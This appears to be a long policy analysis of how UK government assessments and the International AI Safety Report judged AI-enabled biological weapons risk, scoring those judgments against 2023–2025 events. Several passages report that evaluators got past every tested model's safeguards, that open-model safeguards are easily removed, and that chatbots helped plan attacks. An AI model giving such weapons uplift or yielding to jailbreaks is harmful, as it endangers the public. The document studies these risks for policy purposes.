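Bioweapons appear in one of GO-Science's five scenarios for 2030. In it, open-source developers release highly capable AI agents in the late 2020s with few safeguards. By 2030, intelligence services are beginning to learn of terrorist groups trying to develop bioweapons with these tools, but the scenario does not include an attack.

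GO-Science stated that "scenarios are not predictions" and didn't give any of them a probability. It left out benign futures and new government interventions because it wanted policymakers to test their plans against difficult conditions. Bioweapons appear in one of the five scenarios, but this doesn't imply a 20% chance.

Annex A comments on the likelihood of a much broader danger, that AI could threaten humanity's existence. According to the summary in the UK government's web version, many experts consider this "highly unlikely", while the main text has "very low likelihood". On the yardstick in Annex B, "highly unlikely" means a 10–20% chance, which few people would call very low for human extinction. GO-Science was presumably using the phrase in its everyday sense, so a reader who applied the Annex B scale to Annex A could badly misread it.

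### How the press reported the biological part

In their conclusions, the assessors worried that a poor understanding of AI could lead to "disproportionate public anxiety". The first news reports were fairly restrained.

The BBC's *AI could worsen cyber-threats, report warns* came out before Sunak's speech. It opened with cyber-attacks and trust in online content, roughly in line with Annex B's ranking, and its second sentence included the warning that AI could "even help plan biological or chemical attacks by terrorists". It also mentioned that attackers would struggle to get knowledge, materials and equipment, but it omitted the judgment that supply chains would almost certainly remain an impediment.

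The BBC also changed some of the wording. Annex B says that existing models "can be used to assemble knowledge", but the BBC reported that AI "could" do this by 2025. Turning this into a forecast was understandable, since Annex B lists it among risks that "could manifest by 2025". The BBC also reported that AI would "likely" help make cyber-attacks faster and larger by 2025, while the paragraph in Annex B says only that it "can". Readers who knew the yardstick would have taken "likely" as an official estimate of 55–75%. CIR Magazine's *Report warns AI could worsen cyber threat* repeated both the added "likely" and the claim about planning biological attacks.

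Sunak described the papers as "a stark warning". The first danger he listed was that, if people got this wrong, AI "could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons". Building a weapon takes much more than assembling knowledge about one. Annex B gives his claim some support, since it includes weapons development among the terrorist capabilities that AI could enhance, but he left out the annex's next sentence, which is about supply chains. He did tell people not to lose sleep, but he seems to have been talking about humanity losing control of AI.

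News reports then listed the dangers in the same order he had. Sandle's *UK's Sunak says only governments can tackle AI risks* (Reuters, 2023) named chemical and biological weapons first, in its opening sentence. So did *Rishi Sunak says AI has threats and risks* (2023), a later BBC story republished by the Fijian broadcaster FBC News, although it added that the potential for harm was disputed. Weapons had moved from the second sentence to the first because of a speech, without any new evidence.

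Rachel Coldicutt, an expert on the social impact of technology, told the BBC before the speech that the summit gave too much weight to future risks. She thought the government's reports were calming some of the excitement, and saw a gap between "the political position and the actual technical one".

Newspapers also covered the scenario in Annex A. City A.M.'s *No10* reported that researchers "including UK intelligence experts" had warned that terrorist groups might try to develop bioweapons using AI. GCHQ officials had contributed to Annex A, and the newspaper mentioned that the scenarios weren't government policy. But the warning came from one of five imagined futures, and readers could easily have thought it was based on what the agencies knew about terrorists' plans.

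## How the UK's 2023 judgments turned out

Annex B set a deadline of 2025 for its judgments, which has passed, so they can now be checked. Many official statements about AI and biological weapons can never be shown to be wrong because they have no end date.

### When the period ended

The assessors gave inconsistent deadlines. They used the 18-month period, which ended in late April 2025, but also "by 2025", which could mean before 1 January of that year, and "to 2025", which could include all of it. The UK government also expected any extra risk from AI-driven biotechnology to be felt "beyond 2025", which makes most sense if the period included 2025. The end of December 2025 is therefore the fairest deadline.

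The choice of deadline affects which events count. A soldier blew up a truck in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025, a bomber attacked a clinic in Palm Springs about three weeks after the 18 months ended, and Indian police uncovered a plot to make a biological toxin in November 2025. A later deadline also helps the assessors where they predicted that something would happen and hurts them where they predicted that it wouldn't.

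### Attackers who consulted chatbots

The Las Vegas attacker was a US Army special forces soldier who shot himself just before the explosion. According to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*, he used ChatGPT to research how much explosive he would need and where to buy fireworks. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that he made these queries on 27 December 2024, the day before he rented the truck. The local sheriff called this use of AI a "game changer". That seems too strong, because the truck contained consumer fireworks and camp fuel, a search engine could probably have answered much of what he asked, and nobody has shown that he needed ChatGPT to carry out the attack.

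On 17 May 2025, a man drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, killing himself and injuring others. The US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* cites records from an AI chat application, which show that he had researched how to make powerful explosions. It also alleges that a man who shared his beliefs shipped him about 180 pounds of an explosive precursor, stayed with him for two weeks while they ran "experiments", and later paid for another 90 pounds. The chatbot may have provided some early information, but the plot would probably have gone ahead without it. It is less clear whether the plot would have gone ahead without the accomplice, who allegedly provided the material.

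Two other cases from 2025 are similar. The Week's *Were ChatGPT, YouTube used for Delhi Red Fort blast?* (2026) reports that India's National Investigation Agency (NIA) accuses a bomb-maker of using ChatGPT and YouTube to learn about explosive devices before a car bombing in Delhi in November. The agency calls this the "democratisation of terror technology", although YouTube had been available for 20 years. WTOP News' *What to know about how a suspect in the killing of 2* (2026) reports that Florida prosecutors believe ChatGPT advised the man accused of a university shooting in April on weapons, timing and location. OpenAI denies responsibility. The Delhi and Florida accounts are allegations, and none of the four cases involves biology.

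### The ricin plot in India

The closest known case to a biological one came in November 2025, when anti-terrorism police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor who was allegedly making ricin, a plant toxin, for the Islamic State's Khorasan branch. A source in the investigation told ThePrint (*Deadly recipe, unfinished plan*) that the doctor hadn't finished the process and that the police didn't yet know how pure the product was. As a toxin, ricin counts as a biological weapon, but it can't spread from person to person.

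Indago's *Assessment of Disrupted ISKP-Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025) says that the doctor followed detailed instructions from a handler abroad and used search engines and ChatGPT to research materials and where to get them. Indago sells software that drafts intelligence reports, and it generated this one from news articles without editing the text. Alexe's *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (2026) repeats the claim as an early example of AI use in a toxin plot, but takes it from Indago, so it is not independent evidence. The claim may well be true, since Indago cites several Indian news reports for it.

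Even so, the chatbot probably contributed little. The Federal's *Hyderabad doctor’s ricin terror plot* reports that the handler sent instructions over Telegram. According to the Deccan Chronicle, the doctor told interrogators that he had been researching ricin for 15 years, which would mean he started more than a decade before ChatGPT existed. This account needs some caution because the newspaper also reported that he had already made ricin, which contradicts ThePrint.

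The NIA, which took over the case in January 2026, also seems to have given little weight to the chatbot. Its statement, quoted in Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case*, described handlers, weapons and a home laboratory but didn't mention AI. Within about ten days of this charge sheet, the agency also filed charges in the Delhi bombing, and there it did mention ChatGPT. It would presumably have mentioned AI here too if it had thought AI was important, although the full charge sheet may contain more than the statement.

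One ricin plot in 2025 also isn't evidence that AI is making such plots more common. Alexe cites an Indian defence institute's count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s, nearly one a year. None caused mass casualties, because the perpetrators generally produced crude, impure material.

In a smaller American case, a man suing OpenAI claims that his wife used ChatGPT to plan to poison him with a toxic plant, according to Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband*. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case the following April for insufficient evidence. Even if the claim is true, a domestic poisoning is very different from an attack with the weapons the assessors had in mind.

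### Why the lack of a public case proves little

No public case from before the end of 2025 seems to show an attacker getting further with a biological weapon because of AI. This is only weak evidence that the risk was low. If the chance of an AI-enabled biological attack was 4% a year, the probability of seeing none in the 26 months from the end of October 2023 to the end of 2025 would be about 92%. If the chance was 0.2% a year, it would be 99.6%, so seeing no attacks hardly helps to tell the two apart. Even at 20% a year, seeing no attacks would have been more likely than not.

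Public cases also depend on what investigators can find. KRDO reports that police increasingly use chat histories as evidence. To get them, police need a suspect, and then the suspect's device or a company's records. Someone who runs an open model on a private computer leaves no records with a company. Intelligence agencies may also keep a foiled plot secret. A successful attack that killed many people would be much harder to hide, although officials might not learn that the attacker had used AI. The public record is therefore fairly good evidence that no mass-casualty attack took place, but poor evidence that nobody tried.

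### Scoring the judgments

The table gives verdicts on seven judgments from Annex B that bear on biology, using the end of 2025 as the deadline.

| Judgment | Estimative word | Test | Evidence by the end of 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI continues to lower barriers for less sophisticated attackers | Almost certainly | True if any kind of attack became easier for them; false if none did | Attackers used chatbots for research, but nobody measured how much this helped | Held in general; not scorable for biology |
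| AI enables such people to carry out attacks that were previously beyond them | Almost certainly | True if someone succeeded who would have failed without AI; false if nobody did | None of the physical attacks above clearly qualifies | Not scorable |
| Supply chains remain an impediment to using AI for sophisticated physical attacks | Almost certainly | True if getting materials still delayed or stopped attackers; false if it was no obstacle | No known sophisticated attack; materials for crude ones were easy to buy | Held, on a generous reading |
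| AI speeds up some of four technologies, including biotechnology | Realistic possibility | True if AI made some of them advance faster; false if it didn't | AI tools designed proteins and a virus that infects bacteria | Held, in that it happened |
| Open models overtake the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely | Forecast right if commercial models stayed ahead; wrong if an open model led | Open models came close, but didn't lead overall | Held |
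| Risks emerge that nobody anticipated | Almost certainly | True if one new risk appeared; false if none did | Lawsuits blamed chatbots for mental health crises and suicides | Held |
| AI can be used to assemble knowledge for attacks, including biological ones | None | True if models could provide such knowledge; false if they couldn't | Attackers researched explosives; a ricin suspect allegedly researched materials | Held, but with no probability to score |

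None of the judgments failed, but the evidence for several of these verdicts is weak. Experts broadly agree that barriers are falling, but they disagree about how much this matters. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that does research for the US government, published the view that AI lowers barriers but is "highly unlikely" to give an unskilled person dramatic capabilities. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that the fall in barriers is "set to accelerate". Both statements could be right, but neither is a measurement.

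Whether the supply-chain judgment was right depends on what "sophisticated" means, which the assessors didn't define. The FBI said the Palm Springs bomber had access to a large quantity of "commercially available chemical products" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). According to Indago, the ricin suspect bought his supplies online and in local shops. The judgment looks doubtful if a home ricin laboratory counts as sophisticated, since he seems to have had trouble processing the material, not buying it. Otherwise, there is no public case to test the judgment against.

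The biotechnology judgment gave the event a 40–50% chance, so neither outcome would show that the assessors were wrong. It is also hard to say how fast biotechnology would have advanced without AI. *Generative AI for Biosciences (2025)* describes generative AI as becoming integrated into the field, but that description doesn't measure acceleration. RFDiffusion was already designing proteins when the assessors wrote, so the event had arguably happened before they forecast it, though they may have meant a larger change. Their related judgment, that the extra risk would "likely" be felt after 2025, has no end date, so it can never be shown to be wrong.

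The forecast about open models is the best of the seven because it makes a clear comparison and could easily have been wrong. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests, but OpenAI had already announced its stronger o3. The result isn't very reassuring for biology, because an open model can be useful to an attacker without being the best, and the open models of late 2025 were well ahead of the commercial models available when the assessors made their forecast.

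The prediction of unanticipated risks was almost bound to come true, because many different harms could have fulfilled it. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) mentions a growing number of lawsuits that accuse chatbot makers of contributing to mental health crises and suicides. The claims remain contested. Annex B doesn't list this danger, though somebody in government may have thought of it.

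The statement about weapon instruction was true when the assessors wrote it and is still true. Meyer (2026) reports in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got four popular chatbots to help plan attacks.

### A Brier score for Annex B

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened. For a yes-or-no event it is (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

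The yardstick gives ranges, so the simplest approach is to use the midpoint of each. "Almost certain" becomes 0.975, which gives a squared error of 0.0006 if the statement is true and 0.95 if it is false. "Realistic possibility" becomes 0.45, which gives 0.30 if the event happens and 0.20 if it doesn't. "Highly unlikely" becomes 0.15, which gives 0.02 if the event doesn't happen.

Five of the seven judgments have both an estimative word and a verdict that can be scored, if the general verdict on barriers counts. Their average penalty is 0.065, well below 0.25. More than 90% of the total penalty comes from the biotechnology judgment, the only one of the five on which the assessors expressed real doubt. They scored well on the other four mainly because they were nearly certain of things that were hard to get wrong.

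The average is also very sensitive to the supply-chain verdict, which can depend on whether a home ricin laboratory counts as "sophisticated". Changing that verdict from held to failed would raise the average to 0.255, slightly worse than answering 50% to everything.

A good score on five judgments can't establish that the assessors were well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as their estimative words imply. An overconfident organisation whose "almost certain" judgments come true only 80% of the time would still get three out of three right about half the time, since 0.8³ is 0.51. It would need to make 14 such judgments before the chance of a perfect record fell below 5%.

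That calculation assumes the judgments are independent, and these aren't. If AI progress had stalled in early 2024, barriers might have stopped falling and fewer new risks would have appeared. The three "almost certain" judgments therefore provide less evidence of calibration than three independent judgments would. The government could check its calibration properly by scoring hundreds of precisely worded judgments from many assessments.

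### Could the wording have been wrong?

There is a good case that the assessors were right to be cautious. They put digital risks first, expected physical obstacles to remain, and thought that the risks from AI-driven biotechnology would mostly come later. The public record up to the end of 2025 fits this, as it shows no wave of AI-enabled biological attacks. The attackers who consulted chatbots used bombs and guns, and the ricin suspect, who had a medical degree and a handler, had not finished making the toxin.

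However, the paragraph on weapons would also have been consistent with such a wave. If a group had used a chatbot to help make a pathogen in mid-2025 and killed thousands of people, it would still have been true that AI "can" be used to assemble knowledge. The statement that AI "could" make barriers fall faster would have looked prescient. Even the judgment about supply chains could have stood, because attackers sometimes overcome impediments.

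This second reading is stronger for the weapons paragraph. The paragraph's wording fits both a quiet two years and a catastrophe, so the quiet two years aren't evidence that it was right. The supply-chain judgment deserves a little more credit, because a series of sophisticated attacks with easily bought materials would at least have cast doubt on it.

A testable version of the judgment might have read: "It is highly unlikely that, by 31 December 2025, a non-state attacker will injure anyone with a biological weapon that an AI system helped to make." People would still argue about "helped", but chat logs could settle many disputes, and the assessors would have had to choose between "highly unlikely" and "remote chance". They may have had good reasons not to publish such a forecast, since it could reveal what the agencies know about particular groups. The government may still have made one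 in secret and scored it afterwards.

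## UK risk registers and AI Security Institute measurements since 2023

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), which isn't about AI, gives likelihoods that cover biological attacks. It is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious dangers facing the country, from floods and power cuts to terrorism. An earlier edition came out in August 2023, and the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) followed on 14 July. All three editions include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, has measured how well AI models perform biology tasks but has not estimated how likely an attack is.

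### Reasonable worst cases

For each risk, the responsible department first writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the event that officials and outside experts find plausible after excluding highly unlikely variations. The department then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a fixed period. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that this period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. The department also scores the scenario's impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic).

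Officials judge the likelihood of an attack by weighing intent, capability and the vulnerability of the targets. They combine these into one percentage chance over two years, which they score from 1 to 5 using five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. The lowest three bands together cover the yardstick's "remote chance". If the yearly chance of an attack rose from 0.2% to 4%, the two-year chance would rise from 0.4% to 7.8%, and the score from 2 to 4.

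The verbal labels are less helpful. The government called the 5–25% band "highly unlikely" in the 2025 register, although the same words mean 10–20% on the yardstick, and then called it "High" in its 2026 guide. Other publications have repeated both official labels. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* described cyber risks in the band as "highly unlikely", while *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from BCI, a professional body for business continuity managers, said that a pandemic, which is in the same band, had "a high likelihood of occurring".

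Each likelihood score applies to one scenario, not to a whole class of attacks. If AI led to more small-scale poisonings, the score for a large-scale attack could stay the same. If AI made a worse kind of attack plausible, officials might rewrite the scenario around it, and the new scenario could have a lower likelihood score than the old one even though the country was in more danger.

It is also unclear how officials decide which variations to set aside. They seem to judge how far-fetched a variation is compared with other versions of the same event. They can't be using "highly unlikely" in the yardstick's sense, because the register includes scenarios with a chance below 0.2%. An attack with an AI-designed pathogen could be among the variations they set aside, and the public wouldn't know.

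### Biological events on the 2026 grid

The 2026 guide includes a grid of likelihood and impact. These are the positions of its CBRN attacks and its two main entries on human disease:

| Entry | Impact | Likelihood | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 5, catastrophic | 5–25% | Five years |
| Outbreak of an emerging infectious disease | 4, significant | 5–25% | Five years |
| CBRN attack (entry 7) | 5, catastrophic | 1% or less | Two years |
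| CBRN attack (entry 9) | 4, significant | 1–5% | Two years |
| CBRN attack (entry 8) | 2, limited | 5–25% | Two years |

On the grid, the attack (entry 7) is less likely than a national power outage, which is less likely than a pandemic. The attack must therefore be in one of the two lowest bands, so its likelihood is "1% or less". The order was similar in the previous edition. BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025) reported that a pandemic was the most likely of the catastrophic risks and that large-scale CBRN incidents were less likely.

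The different time periods make the gap between a pandemic and an attack look larger than it is. If the chance of the catastrophic attack is 1% over two years and stays constant, it is about 2.5% over five. A pandemic would still be at least twice as likely. The government assesses pandemics as a non-malicious risk, so a pandemic started on purpose would presumably belong under CBRN attacks.

Each CBRN entry covers four kinds of weapon, so none of these figures is an estimate for biological weapons alone. The UK government gave two non-biological attacks as British examples in the 2023 edition's entry *Smaller scale CBRN attacks*. They were the 2006 killing of Alexander Litvinenko with radioactive polonium and the 2018 attack on Sergei Skripal with the nerve agent Novichok. A combined likelihood score could stay the same if the likelihood of a biological attack rose while that of another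 kind fell.

The top impact score also covers a wide range of harm. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a "moderate" impact can include up to 200 deaths. The catastrophic attack gets the same score of 5 as a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill, so the score can't show whether AI has made the worst attack ten times deadlier.

### AI as a chronic risk

The register covers acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. The government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the country's security, economy or way of life. In a February 2026 parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis confirmed that the 2025 register refers to AI as mainly a chronic risk. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps a separate AI risk register covering national security,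 defence, the economy and society.

The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) is the main public document on long-term risks and covers 26 of them. Jarvis said that it includes AI. Its biosecurity sections cover the expansion of engineering biology, animal diseases and antimicrobial resistance. AI has no position of its own on the grid because the government uses a separate method for chronic risks.

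AI could still change a CBRN attack's position in the register, but there is no public sign that it did so between 2023 and 2025. None of the 11 key changes the government listed for that period concerned CBRN attacks or pandemics. This is only weak evidence that officials thought AI made no difference. They had recently begun to reassess risks on a rolling basis, and the 2025 edition contained only the first wave of updates, so they may not have reached CBRN attacks yet.

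The 2026 guide requires whoever is responsible for an acute risk to provide evidence, at every update, of how chronic risks such as AI make it worse. The government gives the example of cyber-attacks, which AI can make faster, more efficient and easier to launch, but gives no biological example. It also says that further evidence has strengthened several assessments of terrorist and state threats, but does not say whether their likelihoods rose or fell.

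### Models against biologists

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) summarises two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. The Institute doesn't name the models, and it withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

One test has more than 280 open-ended biology questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. Human experts scored 38%. Models scored lower than the experts in 2022 and first outscored them in early 2024. By 2025, the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts in relative terms, which is a score of about 61%.

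Most of the experts in the human baseline had PhDs, but the Institute also accepted people with equivalent professional experience, such as at least four years in biosecurity policy, who may have had little recent laboratory experience. A broad test also probably favours a model trained on text from every speciality over a biologist who has worked in one or two.

Models did even better at troubleshooting, where the questions describe common problems in experiments. Experts scored 44% on the biology questions. A model first beat them in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model the Institute tested could do so, with the best scoring a little over 80%. Other AI models marked the answers, and the Institute says it is still checking how good such marking is.

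A harder version of the test uses photographs, for example of a contaminated dish or equipment a beginner has set up. Experts scored between 42% and 64% on its three tasks, and models first outscored the experts in mid-2025. This version comes closer to testing tacit knowledge than written questions do, because a novice may not know how to describe what has gone wrong.

The Institute also asked models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. It scored them out of 10, and a score below 5 meant the protocol lacked at least one essential component. Models began to produce feasible protocols in late 2024, and the Institute confirmed in a laboratory that some of them could work. Models were less successful at designing small circles of DNA for genetic engineering. They could find the pieces in online databases but struggled to combine them into a complete design.

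### Tests with novices

The Institute measured uplift by asking people without specialist training to write a protocol for a virology procedure. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The 4.7 figure is a ratio of odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share who succeed, so it doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded with AI. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, the rate with AI would have been about 34%, more than three times as high. If half had succeeded, it would have been about 82%, or about two-thirds higher. The Institute reports the ratio without the two success rates, so readers can't tell which case is closer.

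The evidence about wet lab work, which involves handling real materials, is much thinner. The Institute says that in its internal studies, novices with access to a language model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", and that those who interacted with the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates or comparison with people who lacked AI.

The link between heavier use and success could mean the advice helped. But keener participants may have both asked more questions and worked harder, and people who got further may have had more to ask about. A randomised comparison with published results would provide stronger evidence than any of the question tests. The Institute says it aims to release more of its findings on wet-lab tasks.

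### What the Institute doesn't conclude

The Institute warns that its report "should not be read as a forecast". Its tests may overstate what people can do with a model in practice, because they don't capture every obstacle, such as cost and delays. They may also understate what the models can do, because the Institute often can't retrain the models and doesn't always build the best tools around them.

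Still, the Institute draws one conclusion about the real world, which is that some of the barriers keeping risky research to trained specialists "are eroding". The protocol trial supports this for planning an experiment, but the published evidence on carrying one out is too thin to show how far the barriers have fallen. In the risk register's terms, the test results are evidence only about attackers' capability.

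An attacker would also have to get past a model's safeguards. The Institute's experts did this with every system they tested, but it has become harder for some. They needed 10 minutes to get one leading system to answer requests related to biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The Institute expects a novice would take far longer.

Safeguards are much less effective on models that anyone can download, because users can easily remove them. The Institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap held for biology, open models would have matched the closed models of October 2025 by about the middle of 2026. However, the estimate comes from general benchmarks and software tasks, and the Institute hasn't published one for biology.

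### The Biological Security Strategy

The UK government has commented on AI and biological threats most directly in its progress reports on the Biological Security Strategy, a 2023 plan to make the UK resilient to biological threats by 2030. In the first report, *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025), the government wrote that AI-enabled scientific tools and engineering biology "have the potential to introduce new risks of misuse". By then it had also set up a permanent team to evaluate how advanced AI could assist chemical and biological misuse, and had worked with companies on their own capability thresholds.

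The same report describes the biosecurity risks facing the country as "more likely" in the years to 2030. That description is closer to a judgment of likelihood than any of the report's statements about AI, but it covers natural outbreaks and accidents as well as attacks. The government gave no probabilities and didn't say how much more likely the risks were.

A year later, the UK government used stronger wording. In its 2026 implementation report for the *UK Biological Security Strategy*, it dropped the word "potential" and wrote that recent advances "introduce significant biological security risks". It argued that they give people cheaper access to the skills and knowledge needed for high-risk research, providing "new opportunities for hostile actors" to pursue biological weapons. The advances include DNA synthesis, sequencing and laboratory robots as well as AI, so the judgment isn't about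 AI alone. The Institute's results came out between the two reports and may have influenced the change, but the government didn't explain it. Elsewhere in the report, the government was more tentative, writing that technology "may" help malicious actors acquire harmful biological materials.

The government published this strategy report on the same day as the 2026 register. The register's guide gives likelihoods for CBRN attacks, and the report describes how technology could help attackers, but neither includes an estimate of how much AI adds to the likelihood.

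The government planned to publish a second *Frontier AI Trends Report* by mid-2027, with further tests of models in biology, to inform its policy. It was also reviewing how easily people can get plants used to make lethal toxins, which matters whether or not an attacker uses AI. And it intended to consider options for legislation on the misuse of AI-enabled biological capabilities "as soon as parliamentary time allows". The government's website now labels the report as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, so any such law will depend on that government's successor.

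## The International AI Safety Report, edition by edition

Between May 2024 and February 2026, the International AI Safety Report series covered biological weapons in an interim report, two full reports and two short Key Updates. Later editions described AI's abilities in much stronger terms, but no edition estimated how likely an AI-enabled attack was.

### May 2024: no "clear current threat"

Bengio and his contributors covered biology under "dual use science", meaning research that people can use for good or harm. Their main judgment in that section was that general-purpose AI systems for biological uses "do not present a clear current threat". In the executive summary, they worded it as "no strong evidence" that current systems posed this risk.

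The rest of the section supports only the executive summary's version of the claim, because the few studies of uplift had "mixed" results. The introduction warns that in many cases the report "does not put forward confident views".

The contributors also listed open questions. Experts agreed that models able to process images and video would be better at troubleshooting laboratory work in real time, but nobody had tested this. Researchers could already automate parts of chemistry, but experts weren't sure the same methods would work in biology, because living systems are harder to automate. Automated laboratories probably cost too much for all but the most advanced attackers, although commercial cloud labs might partly remove that barrier. Nobody had investigated whether AI could strengthen defences either, so measuring only its help to attackers would have left out part of its effect on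 risk.

### January 2025: plans that evaluators preferred

Eight months later, the first full *International AI Safety Report* stated that general-purpose AI was "lowering some barriers" for both novices and experts to developing chemical and biological weapons.

Much of the new evidence came from OpenAI's tests of o1, a model it released in September 2024. Evaluators rated o1's plans for producing biological threats above plans by experts with PhDs 72% of the time. They preferred its laboratory instructions to PhD-written ones 80% of the time, up from 55% for GPT-4. On questions about the last stage of an attack, accuracy rose from 15% for GPT-4o, released that May, to 80% for o1.

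These are large gains, but the evaluators compared documents, and nobody published a test of whether people could carry out the instructions. The instructions also left out crucial safety details, such as when to wear protective equipment. The summary box at the start of the section overgeneralizes the result with its claim that models can write instructions that "surpass plans written by experts with a PhD", since o1 didn't win 28% of the comparisons. The executive summary's wording, "sometimes performed better", is more accurate.

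The International AI Safety Report was also inconsistent about novices. It said that AI "amplifies weapons risks by helping novices", but its summary box described the practical value to novices as uncertain. The more cautious claim has better support. Some tests had shown novices making plans faster with AI than with the internet alone, but OpenAI hadn't tested how useful o1 was to novices, and nobody had published an evaluation of novices doing laboratory work under a model's instruction.

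After its tests, OpenAI raised its rating of the biological risk from its best model, o1, from "low" to "medium". The rating was based on the conclusion that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. The report includes the change in the key findings at the front, where readers could mistake one company's rating of its own model for an official judgment of how likely an attack is.

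Some of the gaps the writers listed came from secrecy and legal limits on testing, and others came from the studies themselves. Researchers had few standard benchmarks, and they used "novice" for anyone from a member of the public to someone with a degree in the subject. An "expert" could have a new PhD or decades of experience. A study could therefore find that AI helped "novices" even though everyone in it had studied biology for three years.

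The edition was partly out of date when it came out. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI then shared early results for a stronger model, o3. Bengio added a note asking readers to remember that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written. He wrote that there was no information "to confirm nor rule out" major new risks. In the virology troubleshooting study, o3 later outperformed 94% of experts.

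### October and November 2025: the Key Updates

The First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* was meant to cover developments that couldn't wait for the next full edition. It judged that AI systems "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons" and called the evidence "limited and contested".

Taken literally, this is weaker than the January judgment, because a tool that is already lowering barriers is already assisting somebody. The writers may have meant assistance large enough to matter, but they didn't explain. In the main text they put the uplift in the near future, but in the chapter's summary box they wrote that AI capabilities "are uplifting both biological and cyber threats", so someone who reads only the box will think the uplift has already arrived.

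Besides the virology study, the report's new evidence was mostly about research in general. AI "co-scientists" could handle some work, such as generating hypotheses and designing experiments, that had previously taken teams of experts weeks or months. Cloud labs could shorten some experiments from months to hours. The report concluded that skills whose scarcity had held back weapons development might become more widespread. That is plausible, but the examples come from legitimate science, where users have money, colleagues and no need to hide. The report acknowledged that many of the studies lacked peer review or independent replication, and that experts still disagreed about whether current systems would substantially help realistic attackers.

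They also reported that three developers had released models with stronger safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic couldn't rule out that further testing would show its model had crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI couldn't rule out that its models might help novices make biological weapons. Google DeepMind had found that its model had enough knowledge of CBRN weapons to count as an early warning sign.

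A month later, the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* combined these into one sentence. It said all three developers had run tests that "could not rule out" misuse of their models to help create biological weapons. The new sentence is simpler and sounds more alarming, because three companies now appear to have reached the same conclusion about the same weapon. The update cited no new tests to support the change.

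The November update is about safeguards and contains no new judgment of biological risk, but one of its findings is relevant to biology. Early evidence suggests that removing harmful material from a model's training data works better against complex misuse, such as help with weapons, than against simple misuse, such as offensive text. The update cautions that developers can't easily be sure they have removed all of it, because training datasets are so large.

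### February 2026: expert-level scores and "substantial uncertainty"

In the second full report, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems now "match or exceed expert performance on many benchmarks" that measure relevant biological knowledge. But they found that "substantial uncertainty" remains about how this affects risk in practice, because attackers still face material obstacles and uplift studies are difficult to run.

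Their main evidence on ability is a chart of the best scores on several benchmarks over time, with each score given as a percentage of what experts achieved. A score of 100% means that a model matched the experts, who may have got most of the questions wrong. The scores come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which develop the kind of models that the chart compares. The panel was relying on results that outsiders often can't check, though a company that wanted to look safe would have little reason to exaggerate them.

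The 2026 edition again called the evidence on how much AI helps a person "mixed", but that evidence had also changed. In 2024, it consisted of a few studies that showed no clear benefit over the internet. The 2026 edition cited older studies with small or null results and a newer one, by Anthropic, that found substantial uplift. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had jointly funded another study with novices but hadn't yet reported the results.

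Towards the end of the section, the International AI Safety Report went further, saying that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest AI can give "substantially more weapons development assistance than the internet alone", although larger studies are needed to confirm this. This is probably the strongest statement about uplift in the series, but it appears in a paragraph of updates, where few readers will look, rather than among the key points at the start of the section.

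According to Bengio and colleagues, the main gaps are in "translating demonstrated capabilities into risk estimates". Evaluators generally test one tool at a time, while an attacker might combine several, so it is unclear whether the tests overstate or understate the danger. Some evaluators publish few details and others publish nothing, because the results are sensitive. Much of the relevant data is classified, particularly data on how states use AI.

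The writers used evidence published before December 2025, so their judgments don't cover any model released in 2026.

### The wording side by side

The table separates quantities that these passages often conflate. "None" means that the discussion of biological risk contains nothing on the point.

| Edition | Ability | Help to a person | Likelihood | Severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
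| May 2024 | "Growing capabilities" in biology | Studies "do not provide clear evidence" of uplift | No estimate; "debated among researchers" | No estimate; possibly "more harmful versions of existing threats" | No rating; evidence "mixed" |
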